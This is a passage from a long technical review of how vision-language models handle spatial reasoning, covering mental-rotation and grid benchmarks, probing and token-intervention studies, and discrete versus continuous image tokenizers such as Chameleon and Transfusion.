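| o3, left or right | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| o3, which symbol on a given side | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

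GPT-4o-mini's scores fall steadily as the angle between the two viewpoints grows. Its answers seem to describe how the symbol looks from its own viewpoint, which is usually correct when the viewpoints are close and almost always wrong when they are opposite. The decline is not due to the model rotating the scene and making more mistakes at larger angles.

When a question asked about only the symbol or only the side, the reasoning models did best when the viewpoints were nearly the same or nearly opposite, and worst in between. Prunty and colleagues think these models used a shortcut, such as "if the person faces me, swap left and right" or "turn the 6 into a 9". In earlier experiments, people answered such questions accurately but took longer as the angle between the viewpoints grew, all the way to 180 degrees.

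Prunty and colleagues conclude that the models lack the representations that real mental rotation requires. The scores don't justify that conclusion, because equally simple rules exist for the angles in between. For example, if the person in the room faces the right-hand side of the image, their left is towards the top. A model with a complete set of such rules would succeed at every angle without rotating anything. The dip in scores at those angles is good evidence that the models' methods were incomplete, but it doesn't show whether they lacked a picture or a few more rules.

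The same researchers also ran a test with a four-by-four set of shelves, in which someone on the far side, who can't see into some compartments, asks for an object. When the objects hidden from that person didn't matter, o3 chose correctly 97% of the time. When it had to ignore an object that only it could see, its accuracy fell to 37%. When the researchers laid out the shelves in typed characters instead of an image, all the models did better overall, but the pattern of failures was similar. So the models' trouble with other viewpoints doesn't come only from reading images.

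### The missing link with angle

No model in these studies shows the full human pattern, in which answers stay mostly correct and difficulty increases steadily with angle. The letter models come closest, since their accuracy falls as human response times rise, but they average only a few points above chance. GPT-4o-mini's steady decline in the perspective test has a simpler explanation, and the reasoning models improve again near 180 degrees. The purpose-built rotation model described earlier made more turns at larger angles, up to a point, but its designers had built rotation into it.

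Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In *Spatial-IQ*, a benchmark from July 2026, people answered 46.4% of mental-rotation questions correctly at 90 degrees and 45.8% at 180. Judging by these scores alone, angle makes no difference to people either. The models scored between 3.5% and 40.1% at 90 degrees, and the best, a Claude model, was only about six points behind people.

### Coloured grids and arrays of numbers

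People and models sometimes face the same puzzle in different forms. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, has a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule changes the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see the colours, but the puzzle files store each colour as a digit from 0 to 9, and developers usually give models the digits as text.

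Suppose a three-by-three grid has a green line from the top-right corner to the bottom-left. A person sees a diagonal at once. With 3 for green and 0 for black, a model may receive this:

0 0 3
0 3 0
3 0 0

The array contains everything in the coloured grid, so the two are informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, but they needn't be equally easy to use. The model reads the digits in sequence, with other numbers between the green cells, and has to work out from the row breaks that the green cells form a line. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are about 30 digits apart. People would also find most of these puzzles harder in digits, so a gap between human and model scores partly reflects the difference in presentation.

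A high score on text input would not show that symbols are enough, because a model could use the digits as a grid or as symbols. Likewise, one program used the stored list for the cup and the plate as a grid, and another used it as a single symbol.

It would also tell us little about richer images. The largest ARC grids have 900 cells and ten possible colours, and the digits record each cell exactly. Someone has therefore divided the image into meaningful units before the model sees it. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel photograph has three million colour values, and none of them means "cup" or "handle". To describe it in a manageable number of symbols, a system has to decide which details matter, and it may leave out one needed to answer a later question. The triangle puzzles in *Hyperphantasia* need only simple geometry once the solver has the coordinates, but Gemini 3 Pro had to get the coordinates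 from an image and failed on more than half of the puzzles.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Most of the models described so far are at least a year old, and newer ones do better on some spatial puzzles. *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in November 2026 on 40 original puzzles made of black-and-white line drawings. Ten of the puzzles involve spatial operations such as folding a flat pattern into a cube, rotating shapes or projecting them. No text explains the rules. Each model had an hour per puzzle and could write and run programs.

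On the spatial puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 80% at its highest effort setting, averaged over three attempts at each puzzle. The best scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were 70% and 60%, and none of the other five models exceeded 3.3%. As in the letter task, effort greatly affected performance, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 20% at its lowest setting.

These scores suggest that current models can handle at least some folding and rotation. But they are based on only ten puzzles, so each one accounts for ten percentage points. The three leading models also did far worse on the other kinds of puzzle, with none scoring above 13.3% on logic, on working out an unstated rule, or on recognising a code such as Braille. GPT-6 Astra's overall score was 26.7%.

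Hong and colleagues also tested whether advice about representation would help. They wrote two hints for each of ten puzzles. One described how to represent the puzzle's state without giving the rule, and the other gave the rule. Three models each attempted every puzzle three times without a hint and three times with each hint. Without hints, they succeeded in 12.2% of attempts. The advice about representation raised this to 16.7%, and the rule raised it to 51.1%. On the spatial puzzles, the advice about representation produced only one more success in 18 attempts than no hint did.

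For these puzzles, finding the rule was a bigger obstacle than choosing a representation. But the hint could change only what the models wrote down or put into their programs, not the format of their activations. The programs also make the high spatial scores harder to interpret. A model might fold the cube symbolically, with code that uses a table of which faces meet, or pictorially, with code that rotates an array of pixels. Either way, it would first have to read the flat pattern from the drawing, and the code would not show how it had done that.

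## What measurements and interventions inside models show

When GPT-6 Astra writes code to fold a paper cube, the code doesn't show how the model read the flat pattern from the drawing. The model's activations might, but outside researchers can examine them only if the developer has released the weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models with roughly 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. Findings from open models may not hold for the best models, since one open model, Qwen 3 VL, ranked near the bottom on the letter task.

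### Rotation in vision encoders

A vision-language model can't compare the orientations of two objects if its encoder has discarded them. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, trained probes on four vision encoders to see whether they keep enough information to distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image. All four are vision transformers, but they learned in different ways:

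- Google's ViT learned to name the category of each image.
- CLIP learned to match images with their captions.
- DINOv2 and DINOv3, from Meta, learned without labels or captions. Their training rewarded similar outputs for different crops and altered copies of the same image.

The researchers made 20,000 pairs of images for each of seven versions of the task. Some pairs showed objects built from five to nine cubes, and others showed strings of characters or fruit on a table. Half the pairs showed the same thing from two viewpoints, and in the other half one of the two was mirrored. For every layer of every encoder, the researchers averaged each image's patch vectors and trained a small network to decide from the two averages whether the pair matched.

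CLIP and the two DINO encoders did better than ViT. Mason and colleagues suggest that learning to name categories teaches an encoder to ignore orientation, since a cup is still a cup whichever way its handle points. The DINO encoders' success is more surprising, because the altered copies in their training included mirror images. Learning without labels was not enough by itself, since another Meta encoder, trained to fill in missing parts of images, failed at every layer.

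Accuracy was usually highest in the middle layers, and for most encoders it fell towards the final layers. A vision-language model that receives only the final output may therefore miss information about orientation that was present a few layers earlier. In the hardest version, the two views of an object could differ in any direction. Only the largest DINOv3 showed any ability to solve this version, and it did so at around layer 18.

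Accuracy also fell as the researchers allowed the two views to differ more in elevation, the angle at which the camera looks down on the object. Mason and colleagues compare this to people slowing down at larger angles, but the parallel is loose because even the easiest version, which kept the elevation the same, let the object turn by any amount around its vertical axis. Shepard and Metzler's participants slowed down with this kind of turn. A change of elevation also brings different cubes into view, so the two images have less in common.

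Averaging the patch vectors discards their arrangement, so these scores can't show whether the encoder keeps a layout with one part for each region. Another measurement is more informative about format. The researchers rotated a single object through 360 degrees and plotted the averaged vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. In the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the points formed no clear pattern in layer 3 but formed a smooth circle in layer 16, ordered by the object's angle.

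This is some evidence of equivariance, because turning the object moves the internal state in a regular way. But an encoder would produce the same circle if it stored only two numbers, the cosine and sine of the object's angle *θ*. When the object turns by a further angle *φ*, the new numbers are

cos(*θ* + *φ*) = cos *φ* cos *θ* − sin *φ* sin *θ*

sin(*θ* + *φ*) = sin *φ* cos *θ* + cos *φ* sin *θ*

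The multipliers depend only on *φ*, so the same matrix produces the turn from any starting angle. But neither number represents a part of the object. The plot also covers only one object, and equivariance requires the same operation to work for every object.

### Arrows in diagrams

Information in the encoder is useful only if it reaches the language model. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple diagrams of lettered shapes joined by lines and arrows. The main model, Qwen3-VL 8B, named the colour of a line correctly 80.6% of the time, where chance is 12.5%. It was right only 53.9% of the time about the direction of an arrow and 55.9% of the time about whether a path of several arrows linked two shapes, where chance is 50% for both.

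The researchers then trained linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, on individual patches in each layer. The probes predicted a shape's colour best from the patches where the shape was, but they could predict the number of shapes or lines from nearly every patch, including blank background. Scores were almost the same at the end of the encoder and the start of the language model, so the conversion into the language model's vector space kept most of the information the probes could use. Scores changed little over the later layers.

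The evidence about arrows is less clear. In the simple diagrams, probes for an arrow's direction stayed near chance in the encoder and the image tokens, and improved mainly at the words in the question that named the two shapes. In flowcharts with text labels and ordinary layouts, probes for arrows and paths beat chance in both the encoder and the image tokens, but the model answered exactly half of the questions about them correctly. The flowcharts are the better example of information that reaches the language model but doesn't help it answer.

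Yoshida and colleagues report the probe's score at the best patch in each layer. If a probe were only guessing between two answers, and researchers tested it at 300 patches on 200 diagrams, the best patch could score about 60% by luck. A best score slightly above 50% is therefore weak evidence that the information is present.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can solve part of the problem itself. In early trials by Yoshida and colleagues, a probe for the colour of shape A got nearly perfect scores at certain patches. It was outputting whatever colour the patch contained, regardless of whether the patch belonged to A. The team fixed this by adding diagrams without a shape A, for which the correct output was that the shape was missing.

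To find out whether the model used the information, they took the patches where probes had succeeded and replaced their activations with an average over many diagrams and positions. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen patches. For questions about a shape's outline, replacing the successful patches in layer 14 of the encoder lowered accuracy by 46.7 percentage points more than replacing random ones. For arrow direction, the difference was never more than two points in any layer. But the model's accuracy on arrows was already close to chance and could hardly fall, so the experiment can't show whether the model used the information about arrow direction.

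Even a perfect probe doesn't identify the format. Suppose a state represents a cup's position in a three-by-three grid with nine numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₉, which are 1 for the cup's cell and 0 for the rest. A linear probe can calculate the column:

column = (*x*₁ + *x*₄ + *x*₇) + 2(*x*₂ + *x*₅ + *x*₈) + 3(*x*₃ + *x*₆ + *x*₉)

If the state contains just the row *r* and the column *c*, the probe can copy *c*. Asking the probe for the cell instead of the column doesn't separate the two formats either. From *r* and *c*, it can give the cell in row *i* and column *j* the score

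2*ir* + 2*jc* − *i*² − *j*²

and choose the cell with the highest score, which is always the right one. With the cup at the top left, that cell scores 2, the two cells beside it score 1 and the centre scores 0. A grid and a list of coordinates would therefore both give perfect results on both questions.

### A better test of format

Telling a grid from a list requires the test described earlier, which checks whether the activations divide into parts for regions of the image and whether the contents of each part move to the neighbouring part when the image shifts. The operation that moves the contents should work across the whole image and for objects the researcher didn't use to find it. When the image rotates a quarter-turn clockwise, the contents of the top-right part should move to the bottom-right part, and so on around the grid. The researcher can also swap the activations for one region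 between two images to see whether only the answers about that region change.

Checking whether activations differ more when an object moves farther can give the wrong result, because the list of coordinates preserves distance but the plain grid doesn't. In the grid of nine numbers, moving the cup changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the new state is √2 away from the old one whether the cup moves to the next cell or to the opposite corner. In the list of coordinates, the first move covers a distance of 1 and the second about 2.8.

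The researcher should measure distances between the parts. If two regions are three cells apart in the image, moving the contents of one part to the other should take three one-cell shifts.

### Reading points from a chart

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues used probes and interventions to find out why models misread charts. They drew scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions and asked LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 to count the points, give their coordinates, or work out distances and averages. All three models always counted a single point correctly but never counted 16 correctly.

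Linear probes could read the coordinates of every point from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy. The results inside the language models differed:

- In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover.
- In LLaMA-3.2, it rose gradually through the layers but never reached the encoder's level.
- In InternVL3, it stayed fairly high throughout.

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is in passing information from the vision encoder to the language model. In a second experiment, which supports this conclusion, they supplied the correct coordinates in text. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision then did substantially better on the basic questions, so the later arithmetic was not the main obstacle. InternVL3's performance changed little, as it usually listed the coordinates correctly without help.

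The probes alone would be weaker evidence of a loss, because a language model might keep the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the language models extract the coordinates through further, non-linear processing of the encoder's output.

McCarty and Morales cite this study when they argue that models may solve the letter task with language-like information. They say it shows that pictorial information is "lost very early in the language decoder" (the language-model part) and transferred to a linguistic representation. The study supports much less. Its probes tested for coordinates, which both a picture and a list can contain, and a sharp, lasting drop occurred in only one of the three models. None of the experiments tested whether the information had become linguistic.

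In the same study, the researchers also drew plots with 16 to 128 points and asked the models about the whole cloud, such as whether two quantities were strongly correlated or which point was an outlier. Giving the models the correct coordinates consistently made their answers worse. The list of coordinates contained every position, so it was as informative as the image for these questions, but the models used it less well.

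These models may just handle long lists of numbers poorly. A short program could calculate a correlation exactly from the same list, so this result doesn't show that symbols are bad for the task. Training on up to 100,000 examples also raised the models' scores on the two sets of questions combined, from between 54% and 67% to between 78% and 86%. Tartaglini and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign of a limitation in the models' architecture, though another training method might reduce them further.

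### Removing and swapping visual tokens

If the visual tokens preserve the layout of a scene, removing the tokens for one region should mostly affect answers about that region. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, using LLaVA 1.5, which turns an image into 576 visual tokens. They took photographs with one small object of interest and replaced some tokens with an average token just before the language model received them. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications that became wrong.

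| Tokens replaced | Describing the image | Saying whether the object is there | Answering a specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own (12.6 on average) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's and those next to it (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The object's and those up to two away (60) | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| The 40 that most influenced the answer, by a standard measure | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 at random | 2% | 0% | 0% |

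A second model, LLaVA-Phi, was even more sensitive. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours spoiled between 83% and 96% of its correct answers.

The information about an object was therefore close to the object's place in the image but not confined to it, since replacing the neighbouring tokens made a large difference. The percentages probably overstate how local the information is in ordinary photographs, because Neo and colleagues kept only images in which the model failed when they covered the object with noise. This excluded scenes where the model could identify the object from its surroundings.

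*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar replacements in three models and examines objects' location as well as their identity. Removing an object's tokens harmed both classification and localisation, but it harmed localisation more.

Swapping tokens between images tests whether they are enough to change a model's answer, whereas removing them shows that the model needs them. Tartaglini and colleagues swapped the encoder's activations for the patches that contained the data points in two plots. Before the first layer, the model always switched to the other plot's answer, as expected, because swapping activations there is equivalent to swapping pieces of the image. In deeper layers, it switched less often. Swapping a whole layer's activations worked better than swapping only those for the points' patches or only those for the other patches, so the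 answer depended on both.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model can often identify an object without using the rest of the image. To give the coordinates of a point, it must compare the point's position with the numbers on the axes, which are elsewhere in the image. Information must therefore pass between the point's token and those for the axes. A layout with strictly separate parts would make this harder.

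Neo and colleagues also examined the visual tokens inside the language model using the logit lens, which takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final vector into a prediction of the next word. In LLaVA 1.5's later layers, the predicted words often described the contents of the token's image patch. For example, one patch of a patterned sweater produced the start of "diamond". The researchers tested this on 170 images with large objects. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens produced its correct name in LLaVA 1.5, compared with 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B.

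This result suggests a combination of formats, in which the tokens still correspond to places but their contents become more like the model's representations of words. The array in *Computational Imagery* was similar, with a pictorial layout and names in its cells. However, a token that yields the word "sweater" may contain much else that the logit lens doesn't reveal, so it has not necessarily turned into a word.

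### Routes from the image to the answer

A language model builds its answer at the last token of the input, so visual information has to reach that token. It can come directly from the visual tokens or through the words of the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compared these routes, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B.

The researchers ran the model on two images with the same question but different answers. Then they repeated the first run, replacing the activations for the question's words at every layer with those from the second run. If the answer changed to match the second image, the model was relying on visual information that had already reached the question's words. The table shows how often the answer changed in this way.

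| Question | Simple drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3.3% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 98% | 91.4% |
| Where in the image is the object? | 0% | 89.9% |

The model identified objects directly from the visual tokens but took spatial relations from the words of the question. The researchers swapped one layer at a time and found that, in the middle layers, the relation moved to the words. After that, changing the visual tokens no longer affected the answer. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs and drawn shapes differ in the last row because, with photographs, the model has to find the right object among several before giving its location.

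The researchers also blocked the routes that image information takes through the model, instead of swapping activations. On questions about spatial relations in photographs, preventing the question's words from using information from the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 percentage points, from 85.1% to 50.2%. Preventing the last token from using the image directly lowered it by 1.5 points. Blocking that direct route did not harm object identification, although the swaps had shown that the model normally uses it to identify objects.

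The model had a fallback route for identifying objects. When the researchers replaced a photograph with random noise but inserted the words' activations from the original run, the model still identified the object in 81.9% of cases. Blocking a route can therefore show how a model works when damaged without showing how it normally works. The same is true of removing tokens, though in LLaVA 1.5 no fallback preserved most of the answers once the tokens for the object and its surroundings were removed.

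*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar route through the text for videos. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B had to choose between two Italian descriptions that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. The researchers blocked different parts of the text from drawing on the video. When they blocked the whole prompt, Qwen's accuracy on spatial details fell from 67% to about 55%, close to the 54% it scored without any video, and its accuracy on causes fell by 15.5 points. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell by 10.6 points on spatial details and 12.6 on causes. Blocking only the response changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in either model.

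The two descriptions mattered much more than the instruction to choose between them, and nouns were among the words most affected. Visual information thus seems to enter the text largely at words for visible things. However, some of the spatial items are weak tests of layout, because a model choosing between a carpet and a path only has to recognise a surface.

The route that image information takes also depends on how developers build a model. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) compares Chameleon and Emu3, which it calls native multimodal models, with four non-native ones: LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. In the native models, most of the information about an image passes through a single token that marks the end of the image. Blocking attention to that token harmed performance more than blocking attention to all the visual tokens. In the other four, the information travels through many visual tokens.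 Janus and VILA-U can generate images, as Chameleon and Emu3 can, so that ability alone does not explain the difference.

A single end-of-image token can't preserve the layout by having one token per region, but it could still contain the objects' coordinates, or even a small grid spread over its many numbers. The visual tokens before it may also keep their own layout. The bottleneck therefore limits how image information reaches the text, but doesn't determine the format on either side of it. The bottleneck is also avoidable, since *The Narrow Gate* proposes a way to fine-tune such models so that information flows through many tokens again.

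### Position indices and names

To describe a red square and a blue circle, a model has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. If it stored only "red, blue, square, circle", it couldn't distinguish this scene from a blue square and a red circle. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models keep track of which features belong to which object by using indices that stand for positions, regardless of what is there. For an image of a red square to the left of a blue circle, "red" and "square" might both carry the index for the left-hand position, and "blue" and "circle" the index for the right-hand one. When the models attached a feature to the wrong object, Assouel and colleagues could trace the mistake to a failure of this mechanism.

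The indices are symbol-like because the same index can be used for a square, a cup or anything else in that position. They are similar to the object files that Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum cite as evidence of language-like structure in human perception, except that an object file follows its object when the object moves, while a spatial index belongs to a place.

But a map or a table of coordinates also needs an index for each place. If the model's index for "left" is as different from "centre" as it is from "right", its indices work like arbitrary labels. If the indices change steadily across the image, so that the same operation always moves an object one step to the right, they preserve spatial relations, though like coordinates they would not be a picture by themselves.

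*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision-language models compare things much better when they can name them. The tests included finding corresponding parts in different images, matching artificial shapes and matching faces. The logit lens recovered the names of nameable things from the models' activations. Without a name, the models tended to use unreliable descriptions, even when their activations contained the visual details they needed. Similarly, models did much better on the counting task when the shapes had different colours.

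Models' preference for names may come more from training than from any limit on the format of their representations. In *VLMs Need Words*, fine-tuning on a specific task led to strong generalisation that didn't rely on language. This suggests that visual details had reached the model's language-processing layers, because otherwise it would have had nothing to compare.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, estimated where the information behind 26 models' answers came from. The share from the image alone was consistently small, but this does not mean that the models mostly answered from the text. Answering "What colour is the cup?" requires both the question and the image, so the information behind the answer counts as joint. The joint share was high on a general test and a test of whether particular objects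 were present. It was lower on medical questions and one other test, where the text contributed more.

These findings about symbols don't contradict the evidence that visual tokens keep their places. But removing tokens can't distinguish a picture from a list with one entry per square, because both would suffer the same local damage. Neo and colleagues showed that the parts exist and roughly where they are. They did not test whether the contents of one part move to the next when the image shifts. A list might fail that test if the model could use its entries only by looking up their labels.

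The layout does matter for explaining and altering these models. To make LLaVA 1.5 overlook a cup, an engineer would need to know which squares of the image the cup occupied and replace the tokens at and just around those squares. To change Qwen3-VL-4B's answer about whether the cup is left of the plate, the same approach would work only in the earlier layers. In later layers, the engineer would have to change the activations at the words of the question.

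## Training models on discrete or continuous image tokens

Most of the models that researchers have probed take in an image as continuous vectors. Others, such as Chameleon, turn the image into discrete tokens from a finite codebook, so that images and text both become sequences of items from fixed lists. Both designs usually have one token for each region of the image, so comparing them mostly tests how much detail a token can hold and how easily a language model learns to use it, rather than whether an AI system can manage with symbols alone.

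### How vector quantisation works

A discrete image tokenizer has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder converts the image into a grid of continuous vectors, one for each region. The codebook is a list of vectors *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, which the tokenizer learns in training. Vector quantisation replaces each encoder vector *z* with the nearest entry in the codebook, whose number is

*k* = argminⱼ ‖*z* − *e*ⱼ‖

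The token is the number *k*, the value of *j* that minimizes the distance between *z* and *e*ⱼ. To reconstruct the image, the decoder looks up the entry for each token and converts the grid of entries into pixels.

Suppose the codebook has four entries, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (0.9, 0.2) is about 0.2 from the second entry and at least 0.8 from the others, so its token is 2. The vector (0.7, 0.3) is also nearest to the second entry, so it gets the same token. No later part of the system can recover the difference between the two regions.

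Training needs an extra step, because a small change to *z* usually leaves *k* the same and so gives the encoder nothing to learn from. The usual remedy includes this loss:

‖sg(*z*) − *e*ₖ‖² + *β*‖*z* − sg(*e*ₖ)‖²

Here "sg" marks a value that training treats as fixed. The first term moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's vector, and the second, with weight *β*, moves the encoder's vector towards the entry. Entries that are rarely the nearest get few updates, and *MergeTok* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that much of a codebook can fall out of use as a result.

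The savings in storage are large. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values of one byte each. A tokenizer might divide it into a 16-by-16 grid and use a codebook of 8,192 entries. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, each token takes 13 bits, and the 256 tokens take 3,328 bits, or 416 bytes. That is about 1/473 of the original. (The codebook and decoder take up space too, but they are the same for every image.)

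Many different images must therefore share the same tokens. The loss is smaller than the ratio suggests, because most possible arrays of pixels look like static, and a good tokenizer uses its codes for patterns that occur in real images. A patch of plain wall loses little detail. Chen, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Wave-Particle (Continuous–Discrete) Dualistic Visual Tokenization for Unified Understanding and Generation*, expect the most loss in patches with rich colour and varied texture. Small print is also at risk, because if a patch with a tiny 3 and a patch with a tiny 8 get the same token, the decoder will draw the same digit for both. *Multimodal Flow* (2026) points out that the tokenizer limits image quality in any fully discrete model. JPEG files also lose detail through quantisation, because they store rounded numbers for each small block of pixels. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026),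 in *Compression Tells Intelligence*, describe this rounding as the main source of loss in image compression.

### A grid of codes is still a picture

In the three-by-three scene with the cup and the plate, suppose that codebook entry 7 represents a patch with a cup, 12 a patch with a plate, and 3 a patch of bare table. The tokens are then

7 3 3
3 12 3
3 3 3

The top-left token stands for the top-left region of the image, and neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring regions. The token numbers are only labels, since entry 7 need not be more like entry 8 than like entry 3. The tokens are therefore symbol-like but arranged pictorially, as in the array of names in *Computational Imagery*. A language model receives the tokens row by row, but it can still infer each token's place in the grid from its position in the sequence.

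A model's success with discrete tokens therefore doesn't show that symbols are enough, because the model may be relying on the layout. Better results with continuous tokens wouldn't show that a model needs pictures either, because a table of coordinates can also have continuous values.

### Tokens without fixed places

One-dimensional tokenizers append learned vectors, called queries, to the patch vectors, let the queries collect information from anywhere in the image, and quantise only the queries. The resulting tokens are not tied to a fixed grid, so a token need not represent any particular region. For example, one token might indicate that the image contains a cup and another that the lighting is dim.

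In *MOETOK*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured whether each query in several such tokenizers drew on the same places in every image or on different places depending on the contents. In tokenizers not trained on the meaning of images, the queries mostly drew on the same places. When training also rewarded tokens for capturing what an image shows, a few queries followed objects, while the rest still drew on the same places in every image.

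In one tokenizer, only two of the 256 queries followed the image's contents. A simple classifier identified the main object in 67.0% of images using those two queries, compared with 69.8% using all 256, but the decoder could not reconstruct the images from those two alone. It could reconstruct them almost as well from the other 254 as from the full set. When the researchers blanked out a single query that stayed in one place, the reconstructed image changed in the region that query drew on.

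So most of the tokens came to represent particular places even though nobody had imposed a grid. Their order may still be scrambled, with tokens 5 and 6 representing opposite corners, for example, but a fixed table of which token covers which place would recover the spatial layout. This suggests that a roughly pictorial code is convenient for redrawing an image. Identifying the main object hardly requires such a code, since two tokens were nearly enough for that.

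Guo and colleagues also tested both kinds of tokenizer on image generation. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. With an ordinary encoder, the queries gave an FID of 10.4 and one token per patch gave 12.2. The queries did slightly worse at matching images to category names, with 59.2% correct compared with 61.5%. Giving up the grid therefore did little harm, but neither test depends much on where things are in the image.

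### Chameleon and Transfusion

Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, represents both text and images as discrete tokens. Meta converted each image into codes and trained a single transformer to predict the next token, whether text or image.

*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) kept discrete tokens for text but used continuous vectors for images, with one transformer handling both. The model learns text by predicting the next token, and it learns images by diffusion, which means predicting the random noise added to the image vectors during training. The total loss is the text loss plus five times the image loss. To produce an image, the model outputs a start-of-image marker, receives vectors of pure noise, removes the noise over 250 steps and then returns to text.

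The researchers trained models of both designs with up to 7 billion parameters on the same collection of text and images. The two image tokenizers had the same architecture, data and training compute, but only Chameleon's quantised its vectors. These are the results for the largest models:

| Measure | Transfusion | Chameleon | Compute Transfusion needed to match Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images (FID, lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 3% |
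| Captions (similarity to human captions) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Text-only questions | 61.5% | 59.1% | 60% |

The designs differ in more than their use of continuous vectors. In Transfusion, every patch can draw on every other patch of the same image, whereas in a model that predicts tokens one by one, a patch at the top can't draw on anything below it. When Zhou and colleagues imposed this restriction on a Transfusion model with 0.76 billion parameters, its FID rose from 20.3 to 61.3. Much of the advantage in image quality could therefore come from letting each patch draw on the whole image.

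Transfusion may also have trained on more images. It represented each image with 256 vectors, so if Chameleon used one token for each of the 1,024 cells in its tokenizer's grid, Transfusion trained on about four times as many images for the same number of tokens. The extra images probably made little difference to image quality, because the smaller Transfusion model had almost the same FID with 1,024 vectors per image (21.0) as with 256. They may explain part of the gap in caption scores, because the smaller model scored 16.0 with 256 vectors and 12.0 with 1,024.

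Chameleon's changes to the standard transformer, made to keep training stable, also help explain the text result. In the 0.76-billion-parameter version, these changes lowered accuracy on text questions from 53.7% to 51.9% before the model had trained on any images. Adding discrete image tokens lowered it further, to 48.9%.

A different experiment in the same paper is more relevant to pictorial formats. Transfusion normally uses a simple linear layer to pack patches into vectors. The researchers replaced this layer with parts of a U-Net, a network that combines information from neighbouring places at several scales. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this added only 3.8% more parameters but raised the caption score from 27.2 to 33.7. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with a U-Net scored 28.1, slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter model without one. With the U-Net, the restriction on attention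 also no longer made much difference, as the FID was 16.8 with the restriction and 16.7 without it.

The image vectors were continuous with and without the U-Net, so continuity can't explain these gains. The gains came from the U-Net, whose operations depend on which parts of the image are next to each other. This supports the view that spatial processing makes learning about images easier, although it doesn't show what format the transformer used afterwards.

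### Image tokens as a visual language

Quantisation may produce tokens that lose too much of the image, or tokens that keep the detail in a form that is hard for a language model to learn. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two problems by training the same language models with different tokenizers.

The researchers started from Qwen3, a family of text-only models, in versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and added the image codes to its vocabulary. They then trained the models on up to 60 million samples, most of them images with captions, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. All seven tokenizers were discrete and turned a 256-by-256-pixel image into 256 tokens. They came from three families and differed in codebook size and training method. The two in the GigaTok family were one-dimensional.

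The researchers measured each model's loss when predicting text, images, images from captions, and captions from images. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The table compares two pairs of tokenizers, all tested with the smallest language model.

| Tokenizer | Reconstruction (FID, lower is better) | Loss on captions | Loss on images from captions | Match of generated images to prompts | Questions about images |
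|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaTok | 0.81 | 1.661 | 7.416 | 0.720 | 52.3 |
| GigaTok-DINO | 0.51 | 1.660 | 7.437 | 0.720 | 51.3 |
| UniTok | 1.86 | 1.670 | 6.264 | 0.670 | 57.2 |
| UniTok-sem | 2.23 | 1.655 | 5.848 | 0.690 | 61.3 |

GigaTok-DINO differs from GigaTok in the network that evaluates its reconstructions during training. It reconstructs images better, but the language model did not benefit and did slightly worse on questions. UniTok-sem, unlike UniTok, was also trained to produce tokens that match the image's caption. It reconstructs images worse, but the language model learned its tokens more easily and did better on both tests. The model's uncertainty about the next image token was equivalent to choosing among about 346 equally likely codes with UniTok-sem, compared with about 525 with UniTok.

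Comparisons within a pair are more reliable than comparisons between pairs, because the researchers trained the two pairs with different settings. They ran each main comparison only once, but they also trained one GigaTok model twice, on the same data in different orders, and its scores on the questions differed by only 0.04 points. Data order therefore probably does not explain the four-point gap between UniTok and UniTok-sem.

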